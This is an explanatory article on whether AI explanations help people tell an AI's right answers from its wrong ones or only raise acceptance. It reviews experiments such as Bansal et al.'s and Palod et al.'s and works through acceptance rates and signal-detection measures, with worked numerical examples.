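# Why AI explanations can raise human acceptance of wrong answers as much as right ones

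## How people decide with an AI's answer and its explanation

In AI-advised decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. A doctor may see a program's prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital, or a judge may see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The decision stays with a person, usually because the AI makes mistakes or because law or ethics rule out leaving it to a machine. Many of these systems show an answer alongside an explanation of why they gave it. Explainable AI is the field of research that builds these explanations and studies how people use them. One of its central questions is whether an explanation helps a person notice that an answer is wrong or only makes them more willing to agree.

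### The decision and its four outcomes

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reduces the setting to two steps. The AI recommends an answer for one case, such as a loan application or a product review, and may add an explanation. The person then decides, using the case, the AI's answer and any explanation. The person accepts the AI's answer if their decision matches it and rejects it otherwise. Because the AI's answer is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

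Suppose someone sorts 100 product reviews into positive and negative with the help of an AI that labels 80 of them correctly. The counts are invented:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer is right | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| AI's answer is wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The person accepted 64 of the 80 right answers, so acceptance when right is 80%. They also accepted 10 of the 20 wrong answers, so acceptance when wrong is 50%. Accepting those 10 wrong answers is overreliance, and rejecting the other 16 right answers is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a perfect score would be 100% acceptance when right and 0% when wrong.

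There are only two labels here, so a person who rejects a wrong one gives the right one. The person therefore makes 64 + 10 = 74 correct decisions. Suppose the same person gets 70 right when working alone. The AI has helped, but accepting all its answers would have given 80 correct decisions. Complementary performance means that the person and AI together are more accurate than either alone, which here requires at least 81 correct decisions. To reach that while still accepting only 64 of the right answers, the person would have to reject 17 of the 20 wrong ones.

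Now let the AI attach an explanation to every label, and let the person accept 72 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Acceptance when right has gone up by 10 points and acceptance when wrong by 20. The person catches six mistakes where before they caught ten, and yet total accuracy rises from 74 to 78, because right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one. In general, with two possible answers,

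accuracy = p × (acceptance when right) + (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance when wrong),

where p is the share of the AI's answers that are right. With p at one half, the same change in the two rates would have cut accuracy from 65% to 60%. So a rise in accuracy can't show by itself that an explanation helped anyone spot errors. (Two further quantities, d′ for how well a person separates right answers from wrong ones and the threshold c for how readily they accept in general, keep the two effects apart.)

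The table is also less informative about accuracy when there are more than two possible answers, because people who rely on the AI equally well can still get very different results. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, and they then solve the remaining 90% on their own. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, ends at 82%, while Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, ends at 55%.

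A person who accepts an AI's answer may have given the same answer without it. Of the ten wrong labels in the table, the person might have chosen six without any AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. They count only the cases where the first answer and the AI's answer differ. They measure the share of initial mistakes that a person corrects after right advice, and the share of initially correct answers that the person keeps after wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the first answer already matched the AI's.

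This two-stage procedure has become the usual one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used it, while four showed the AI's answer from the start (some used both). The choice matters because an explanation that people see before forming their own view can anchor them to the AI's answer. Plain acceptance rates are still useful if researchers randomly assign people to see explanations or not. People in both groups should be about equally likely to have reached the AI's answer on their own, so a difference in acceptance between the groups comes from the explanations.

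Fok and Weld object more fundamentally to judging reliance by whether the AI's answer turned out to be right. An AI may recommend approving two loan applications that are identical on paper, and one borrower then repays while the other defaults. By the definition above, accepting the first recommendation was appropriate and accepting the second was overreliance, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when a person defers to the AI in cases where it can be expected to do better than the person. Their standard seems fairer for judging a single decision. The choice of standard matters less for rates over many cases, which experiments on explanations mostly compare. But their objection does point to a limit on how well people can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which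 have a pattern that people can learn to see, from random errors, which don't. If all of an AI's errors are random, the best anyone can do is follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average.

### Kinds of explanation

In an invented example, an AI wrongly labels this kettle review as positive: "It looks lovely and boils in no time. After two weeks the handle came off, and the shop refuses to refund me."

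A feature highlight marks the words or input values that most influenced the answer. Here it might colour "lovely" and "in no time". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method for producing such highlights. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words removed and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the words to the model's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and highlights the words with the largest weights. If the model's probability for "positive" drops sharply whenever "lovely" is missing, "lovely" gets a large weight. The highlight shows what influenced the model, whether or not it should have.

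A written rationale is an argument for the answer, such as "The reviewer praises the kettle's looks and speed, which are what most buyers care about; the handle is a side issue." Prose can express things that coloured words cannot, like a contradiction between two statements.

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model produces on the way to its answer. For the kettle review, it might be "The opening is favourable. The handle broke, which is a complaint. That makes two points of praise against one complaint, so the review is positive." A careful reader could notice that this trace leaves out the refund. Developers first had models write out such steps because doing so improved the models' answers. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) point out in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* that people only later started using traces as explanations to judge whether an answer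 is right. They distinguish the trace from what the user sees of it, and the two can differ considerably in current products. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text its Claude models return is a summary, never the raw trace. According to Google's developer documentation page *Gemini thinking*, Gemini returns only the final output unless the developer turns on summaries.

A two-sided explanation gives arguments for and against the AI's answer, or for rival answers. It would list the looks and speed as evidence for "positive", and the broken handle and refused refund as evidence for "negative". Some designs drop the recommendation and show the person only the evidence for each option.

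### The hope behind explainable AI

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme on explainable AI in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) says the programme aims to create AI that users can "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". A diagram shows a user of today's systems asking "When can I trust you?" and a user of tomorrow's systems who can say "I know when to trust you".

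Ribeiro and colleagues had already given an example in which a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor knows enough medicine to judge whether these are good reasons, and accepts or rejects the prediction accordingly. Similarly, in the kettle example, a reader who sees that both highlights fall in the first sentence may read the second and change the label. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, describe the hope that people will become sceptical of an answer when its explanation doesn't "make sense".

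In some cases, an explanation could easily help a reader catch a wrong answer. Fok and Weld mention a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights something outside the lung. But for explanations to help in this way, wrong answers have to come with visibly worse explanations than right answers do, at least more often than not. The reader has to know enough about the subject to see the flaw, and has to look for it. The reader must then be willing to overrule the AI and able to find the right answer without it.

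An explanation might also work in the opposite direction. Before running their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues said that readers might take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and they declined to predict which effect would be stronger. An example in the paper that introduced LIME suggests the same thing. "Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" shows a photograph of an acoustic guitar that an image classifier took for an electric one, with the fretboard highlighted as the reason. According to the paper, this explanation raises trust in the classifier even though its top answer is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. That is sensible as a judgement of the classifier in general, but it is worrying for someone who has to say which kind of guitar is in the picture, because the plausible explanation supports a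 wrong answer.

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Five years later, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) again found no measurable difference between the effect of explanations on following right advice and on following wrong advice.

### Explanations for debugging and auditing

Neither result counts against using explanations to inspect a model. Developers use them to find faults before release, auditors use them to check that a system complies with the law, and scientists use them to learn from patterns that a model has picked up. These users are judging the model as a whole, and an explanation can be very informative for that.

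For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort messages from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It scored 94% on test messages from the same source. That score gave no sign of a problem, but the highlights in a few explanations made it obvious that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. On web pages gathered elsewhere, its accuracy was 57.3%.

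In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to answer "wolf" whenever it detected snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them right, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the model to work well in the real world. After the students saw highlights of the image regions behind each prediction, three trusted it, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

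The students had to judge a model, and the highlighted snow is strong evidence against it even when its answer is right. The highlight is much less useful to a person deciding whether the animal in one photograph is a wolf. This model relies on snow for its correct "wolf" answers as much as for its mistaken one, so the person can't use the highlight to tell whether an answer is correct and still has to look at the animal.

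## The experiments that established the finding

By 2020, several experiments seemed to show that explanations help. People spotted fake hotel reviews, predicted incomes and judged the fat content of meals more accurately with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone. Bansal and colleagues went back over eight such studies and noticed that in every one, the AI did better by itself than the person and the AI did together. These are four of the eight:

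| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (2019) | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (2020) | 54.6% | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Judging the fat content of a meal | 46% | 74% | 75% |

When the AI is much more accurate than people, almost anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at noticing its mistakes. Suppose someone who judges 74.6% of the hotel reviews correctly starts copying the AI on a random half of them. Their accuracy would rise to 80.8%, halfway to the AI's 87%.

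The 2019 hotel-review experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan shows that an explanation may need little content to raise acceptance. Some participants saw the AI's label with a random heatmap, which coloured words without regard to the AI's reasons. According to the summary in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), this group accepted the label more often, and was more accurate, than the group that saw only the label. The group that saw a genuine heatmap ranked higher still, so the content had some effect. Without the random heatmap for comparison, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the content.

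### An AI no better than the people it advised

Bansal and colleagues picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that agreeing with it more often wouldn't automatically raise accuracy. If a person and an AI get 89% right together and the AI gets 84% right alone, copying the AI on a random half of the cases lowers the team's accuracy to 86.5%.

The researchers recruited 1,626 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, and ran the experiment on three tasks. In two of them, participants sorted 50 reviews, of beers or of books, into positive and negative. The researchers left out ambiguous reviews and chose the rest so that the AI labelled 42 of the 50 correctly, or 84%. In trial runs, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. The third task was 20 logic puzzles, each with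 four possible answers, from a preparation book for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI got 65% of them right, and people alone got 67%. For all three tasks the AI was a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that the researchers trained further.

Participants were randomly divided into groups of around 100. One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. This is a tougher baseline than the answer alone, because confidence tends to be lower when the AI is wrong, so people can already take a low percentage as a sign of a likely mistake.

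The other groups saw the AI's answer, its confidence and an explanation. A top-answer explanation supported only the AI's recommended answer. For the reviews, it highlighted words using LIME, and for the law-school questions, it gave a short written rationale. A top-two explanation also supported the AI's second choice. For the reviews, it used another colour to mark words that favoured the opposite label. An adaptive explanation supported only the top answer when the AI's confidence was high and both answers when it was low.

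Participants in a pilot with 50 people per group asked for better explanations. The researchers therefore added a version of the adaptive explanation for the reviews, in which one researcher hand-picked a short, convincing phrase for each side. They meant it as an upper limit on the quality of such highlights.

For the law-school questions, the researchers found no program that could write reasonable explanations at the time, so a person wrote them all. The preparation book justified only the correct answers. One of the researchers condensed each justification to at most two sentences, then wrote an argument of similar tone and length for every other option. When the AI was wrong, participants therefore read an argument that sounded like the book's justification of a right answer, and they had to find the flaw in its logic.

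On the reviews, participants earned five cents for each correct decision, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95%. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 84% and missed both bonuses. The law-school task had lower bonus thresholds of 30%, 50% and 85%, so copying the AI would have earned a bonus, but not the largest. After each review, participants learned whether they had been right, so they could see how often the AI failed.

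### Gains on right answers, losses on wrong ones

Every group with AI help reached complementary performance on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, participants working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%, while participants who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%. But adding an explanation never improved accuracy significantly over showing just the answer and confidence. With top-answer explanations, accuracy on the beer reviews was 88% (p = 0.24, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time). The hand-picked phrases did not do significantly better than the ones LIME picked.

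The overall figures barely moved because two changes nearly cancelled out. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, people who saw top-answer explanations were more accurate than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The lower accuracy on wrong answers means more overreliance on the reviews, but it is weaker evidence of overreliance on the law-school questions, where a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one. With 42 right answers to eight wrong ones, a gain of one percentage point on the right answers offsets a loss of five points on the wrong ones.

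The book reviews don't fit this pattern. Participants who saw top-answer explanations did 5% better than the confidence-only group when the AI was wrong. People working alone got most of these reviews right, so the researchers suggest that participants may have seen the AI fail on easy cases and learned to discount it, however convincing its highlights were. A sample of participants' comments fits this explanation: 30% of those in the book-review task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the law-school questions. One wrote that they had tried to take the AI's advice for a few rounds and stopped after two incorrect answers. It's a reasonable guess, but the researchers made it after seeing the result, and they mention that other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

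The experiment also contained few wrong AI answers. Everyone who did a task saw the same items, so the AI made only eight mistakes on the beer reviews, eight on the book reviews and seven on the law-school questions. The 5% exception amounts to less than half a review per participant. The main finding also rests on few mistakes, the 15 in the other two tasks. Recruiting more participants would have shown more precisely how people respond to those 15 mistakes, but very little about how they respond to others. The paper reports significance tests only for overall accuracy, not for the split between right and wrong answers.

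Two later reanalyses of the data complicate the finding. One, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, uses the law-school questions to model an ideal decision-maker who accepts the AI's answers exactly as often as the participants did, but always on the most suitable cases. This decision-maker scores almost as well as one who can also choose how often to accept. Participants accepted too often in every group, with or without explanations, but this lowered their scores only slightly. They lost far more by accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

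In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed the beer and book reviews together with data on fake hotel reviews and skin cancer. They estimated how well people separated right advice from wrong (d′) and how readily they accepted advice in general (c). Across 16 conditions with explanations, they found no clear overall pattern in either measure. The conditions varied, and in three of them participants saw an explanation without any AI label. Still, if explanations made people much readier to accept advice in every condition, some sign of it should have appeared.

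### Explaining the second choice as well

The idea for the adaptive explanation came from the pilot, which used beer reviews and a simpler classifier. Top-answer explanations slightly improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Top-two explanations did less harm when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues illustrate why that might be with a review that opens cheerfully but ends with a complaint. The AI labels it positive and highlights the first sentence. A reader who sees only that highlight may stop there, but a second highlight on the ending directs them to the complaint. When the AI was right, the second highlight brought no added benefit, so the researchers tried to show it only where a mistake was likely.

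The researchers set the confidence threshold at the median, about 89%, which split each set of 50 reviews in half. The AI was wrong on seven reviews in the less confident half and one in the more confident half. Participants who saw adaptive explanations agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure. On the beer reviews, they were more accurate than the top-answer group when the AI was wrong, and more accurate than the top-two group when it was right. These effects were smaller on the other two tasks, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly on any of the three.

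One reason may be that people who could already see the AI's confidence had little left to gain. Suppose a participant accepts all 25 of the AI's confident answers on the beer reviews and judges the other 25 alone. They get 24 of the first 25 right. If they get 82% of the rest right, like the participants without any help, their overall accuracy is 89%, the same as the group that saw only confidence. This assumes that the reviews on which the AI is uncertain are no harder than average for people, which is probably generous. To do better, a participant would have to catch the one confident mistake or become more accurate on the uncertain reviews. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the second highlight made people doubt the AI without helping them find the right answer.

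Participants still liked the hand-made adaptive explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. On the law-school questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. Few people seem to have used explanations as their designers hoped. Among the comments the researchers coded, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 described using them to read faster.

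The design may also have anchored participants to the AI's answer, since they saw it from the start. In the review tasks, the highlights appeared directly on the text participants had to judge. Bansal and colleagues think this made it almost impossible to reason independently. They also warn that results from online workers on everyday tasks may not carry over to experts such as doctors.

### Three smaller tests with different explanations

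The experiment on the fat content of meals in the table above comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Participants judged from 24 photographs of plates of food whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants got 46% right without the AI, 68% with its answers alone, and 74% with answers and explanations. Copying the AI every time would have scored 75%, so the rise from 68% to 74% could have come from participants copying it more often, which is the sort of gain that Bansal and colleagues distrusted.

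The experiment's comparison of two kinds of explanation was more informative. Each of the 65 participants in the explanation group saw one kind for half of the photographs and the other kind for the rest. One kind showed four plates that the AI rated as similar to the one in the photograph, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with both, getting 78% right with the similar plates and 81% with the ingredients. When it was wrong, they got 63% right with the similar plates and 48% with the ingredients, which means they accepted its wrong answers 37% of the time with the plates and 52% with the ingredients.

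The pictures of similar plates could make a mistake easy to see. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the pictures could see the difference. Checking a list of ingredients against a photograph takes more thought. Yet people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. The researchers repeated the experiment with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results.

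The effect of an explanation on overreliance depends on the kind of explanation, and people's preferences are a poor guide to which kind is safer. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the difference either, because with three right answers for every wrong one, it works out at about 74% for the plates and 73% for the ingredients. The paper doesn't report how often people accepted wrong answers without any explanation, so the plates may have reduced overreliance, or both kinds may have increased it, with the ingredients increasing it more. Each participant also saw only about three wrong answers with each kind of explanation.

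Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, expected explanations to make people follow the AI more often, but found no evidence that they did. Their 300 participants read short descriptions of real people. Half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and half predicted whether someone had a high income. Within each half, a third worked alone, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation in the form of a rule. The rule named a few facts that were enough to determine the AI's prediction, whatever the other details. An invented example is "more than three earlier offences, and under 25".

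Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. The rules didn't change how often they followed it, and didn't significantly change their accuracy. This is better evidence than the study by Bansal and colleagues in one respect. Each participant here got a fresh random sample of 50 cases, so the results don't depend on a handful of particular mistakes. The AI was wrong on about eight of the 50 income cases and 15 of the 50 reoffending cases.

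The researchers planned the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small rise in acceptance. Many participants may also have paid the AI little attention. When asked about their strategy, 80 of the 200 who saw its predictions described working from the data and didn't mention the AI, while only 16 said they mainly relied on it. A terse rule may also be less persuasive than highlighted words or a prose argument, but nobody compared them on the same cases.

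In a pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications with recommendations from an AI that was wrong on four of them. Participants who saw no explanations accepted 62.0% of the wrong recommendations. A second group also saw the money that the AI expected a lender to gain or lose with each decision, and accepted 70.9%. A third group saw how much weight the AI gave to each of six facts, such as income and credit score, and accepted 62.5%.

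The rise with predicted outcomes came mostly from cases where the AI forecast a loss. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to care more about avoiding a loss than about making an equal gain. They call their findings preliminary, and with so few participants the difference between 62.0% and 70.9% could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 65.9% without explanations and 65.5% with predicted outcomes.

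This pilot does not show that feature explanations are harmless, because the weights described the model as a whole and participants saw the same ones for every application. Unlike the highlights on a beer review, the weights gave no reason for a particular recommendation, so they could do little to persuade participants or warn them of an error. The predicted outcomes did support the particular recommendation, but they came from the same model. If the model's assessment of a borrower was wrong, its forecast of the lender's profit or loss was likely to be wrong in the same direction.

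Researchers have since retested the finding with language models and prose explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often when given a neutrally worded explanation than when given none. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as rarely with explanations as without them.

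## Measuring whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones

### Accuracy can rise without better judgment

Take the earlier formula for accuracy with two possible answers, in which p is the share of the AI's answers that are right. Write it out once for people who see an explanation and once for people who don't, then subtract. The terms that don't depend on acceptance cancel, which leaves

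change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance when right) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance when wrong).

In the beer-review task by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was right 84% of the time. Suppose an explanation raises people's acceptance of both the AI's right answers and its wrong ones by 5 percentage points. People's accuracy rises by 0.84 × 5 − 0.16 × 5 = 3.4 points, even though they miss more of the AI's mistakes and the gap between the two acceptance rates stays the same. If acceptance instead rises by 1 point when the AI is right and by 5 points when it is wrong, accuracy rises by 0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5 = 0.04 points, far too little for an experiment to detect. With this AI, an explanation lowers accuracy only if it raises acceptance of wrong answers more than 5.25 times as much as acceptance of right ones.

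Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider the extreme case of a person who can't tell right answers from wrong ones and accepts a random share of the AI's answers. If the AI is right 70% of the time, this person's expected accuracy is 50% when they accept half of its answers, 58% when they accept 70%, and 70% when they accept them all. Anything that makes this person accept more answers will therefore seem to help, even if they still can't tell which ones are right.

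They also imagine two explanations that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. Suppose 70 out of 100 answers are right, and before seeing an explanation the person accepts 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. With one explanation, the person accepts 30 right answers and no wrong ones, and with the other, 60 right answers and all 30 wrong ones. Someone who looked only at accuracy would call the two explanations equally good.

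Even scoring higher than the AI doesn't prove that a person has any judgment, at least in a small test. A person who accepts the AI's answers at random can't expect to beat it, but may do so by luck. If the AI gets seven of ten cases right and the person accepts seven answers at random, the chance of beating it is about 18%. If the AI gets 60 of 100 cases right and the person accepts 95 answers at random, the chance is about 31%, according to Schoeffer and colleagues.

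With more than two options, a person who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one, so the second term of the accuracy formula becomes (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance when wrong) × r, where r is the share of rejected wrong answers that people replace with the right one. If r is one half, the equal 5-point rise in acceptance above adds 3.8 points of accuracy instead of 3.4, because people would have replaced half of the newly accepted wrong answers with other wrong ones. An explanation may also change r, either by making people suspicious without showing them the right option or by pointing to the right option. Researchers therefore have to report acceptance separately from accuracy.

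When a task has two possible answers, a reader can often calculate the acceptance rates for right and wrong AI answers even if a paper doesn't report them. The calculation requires only the AI's accuracy, the person's accuracy and the overall share of answers accepted. Schoeffer and colleagues did this for an experiment published by Liu and colleagues in 2021, in which people saw either static or interactive explanations. The two groups were almost equally accurate, at 61.5% and 60.7%. The calculated rates imply that neither group showed any ability to spot the AI's mistakes. People with static explanations accepted about 85% of its right answers and 87% of its wrong ones, and people with interactive explanations accepted about 86% and 92%.

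### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in a 1966 book, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. With AI advice, a person reads an answer and any explanation, and forms an impression of how likely the answer is to be right. Right answers tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but some wrong answers look better than some right ones. The person accepts an answer when their impression of it is above some threshold.

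The usual version assumes that the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the person can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means the person accepts answers readily, and a positive c means they are hard to convince.

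Nobody can observe the impressions, but the two acceptance rates are enough to work out both quantities. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, and about −1 for 16%. Put the midpoint at zero, so that the curve for right answers has its centre at d′/2 and the curve for wrong answers at −d′/2. The share of each curve above the threshold is the acceptance rate, so

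z(acceptance when right) = d′/2 − c, and z(acceptance when wrong) = −d′/2 − c.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c:

d′ = z(acceptance when right) − z(acceptance when wrong)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance when right) + z(acceptance when wrong)]

Berger and colleagues use the same formulas for AI advice, although they count only cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed.

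The invented review sorter introduced at the start accepted 80% of right labels and 50% of wrong ones without explanations, and 90% and 70% with them. Without explanations, d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 and c is −0.42. With them, d′ is 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 and c is −0.90. Discrimination fell slightly, so the rise in accuracy from 74% to 78% came entirely from a lower threshold for accepting labels.

A lower threshold for accepting answers can be sensible. If the AI is right 84% of the time, a person with a d′ of 1 gets the highest accuracy, 84.7%, by accepting 98% of its right answers and 88% of its wrong ones. Accepting every answer would give 84%. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer could mean missing a tumour, the person should set a much stricter threshold, even though that lowers their overall accuracy.

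*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives an example of information that raises acceptance but does not help people find errors. In the study, an AI assessed a used car's price once from photographs and once from specifications, then combined the two assessments. Participants who could see that the two assessments agreed accepted the combined advice more often. The researchers had chosen the cars so that this advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

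### Three meanings of "as much"

The claim that explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers as much as right ones can mean that the two rates rise equally in percentage points, in odds, or in z units. These can disagree. Suppose people accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones before they see any explanation:

| | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 80% | 50% |
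| Both rates rise by 5 points | 85% | 55% |
| Both odds of acceptance rise by half | 85.7% | 60% |
| Both rates rise by 0.3 z units | 87.3% | 61.8% |

In the last row, only the threshold changes and d′ stays the same. But acceptance rises by 7 percentage points when the AI is right and by 12 when it is wrong, so it looks as if the explanation made people's judgment worse. People already accepted most of the right answers, which left less room for that rate to rise. For the same reason, the equal rise of 5 points in both rates corresponds to a small improvement in d′, from 0.84 to 0.91.

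An explanation's effect can be equal for right and wrong advice on one scale and unequal on another. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared the effects in log-odds and found no significant difference between right and wrong advice (p = 0.39). A modest difference in either direction is still possible, so this result does not show that the effects are the same.

The z scale has the advantage of being based on a model, but the model may be wrong. It assumes the bell curves have the same width, and a single pair of acceptance rates can't show whether they do. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses A′, an alternative to d′ that doesn't assume bell curves.

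In a small sample, someone may accept every right answer they see, which makes their acceptance rate 100% and z infinite. A common fix, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. Four acceptances out of four then become 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

Researchers can also pool everyone's decisions before working out the rates, but this tends to make d′ too low. If two people each have a d′ of 1, but one has a threshold of −1 and the other a threshold of +1, together they accept about 62% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones, which gives a pooled d′ of 0.62. So if an explanation made people's thresholds more alike, the pooled d′ would rise even if no one got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

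### An experiment with five versions of the same answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers with several kinds of explanation, so their experiment is a good one for trying these measures. They wanted participants to depend on the explanations, which people may ignore if they can solve the problems themselves. They therefore recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. These participants knew enough to follow an explanation but would rarely be able to solve the problem.

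Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that produces a reasoning trace. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Half of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random for each participant. Participants said whether they thought each answer was correct, and "acceptance" here means saying that it was. They received $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. Because they only had to answer yes or no, the formulas for two options apply even though the problems had more than two possible answers.

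The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- One group saw only the answer.
- One saw the answer with the full reasoning trace.
- One saw a summary of the trace, written by another model.
- One saw a one-sided written rationale, in which a model argued that the answer was correct.
- One saw a two-sided explanation, in which a model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

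The table gives the acceptance rates from the paper, with d′ and c worked out from them:

| Shown with the problem | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
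| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fit well with their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided rationales persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell the difference. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers no more often. Their d′ was as high as that of the two-sided group. The one-sided rationale comes closest to fitting the conclusion, but it still raised acceptance by 14 points when the AI was right and by only 4 when it was wrong.

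The paper also says that only with the two-sided explanation did people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than with the answer alone. But people also did both with the summary, though by smaller margins.

The two-sided explanation differs from the trace in its effect on the threshold, c. The two-sided explanation raised d′ by 0.38 and left c unchanged, while the trace raised d′ by 0.41 and also made people readier to accept answers. Better discrimination on its own would have reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but the lower threshold cancelled this out. If people with the trace had kept the threshold of the answer-only group, they would have accepted about 68% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones, almost exactly the rates for the two-sided explanation. Like the two-sided explanation, the summary barely changed the threshold, but it raised d′ by only 0.23.

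### How much weight the figures can bear

These differences are small compared with the chance variation in an experiment of this size. Each group made about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. (The percentages for the answer-only and two-sided groups fit 96 of each, which would mean 24 people rather than 25.) The two-sided group accepted 45 of 96 wrong answers, seven fewer than the 52 accepted by the answer-only group.

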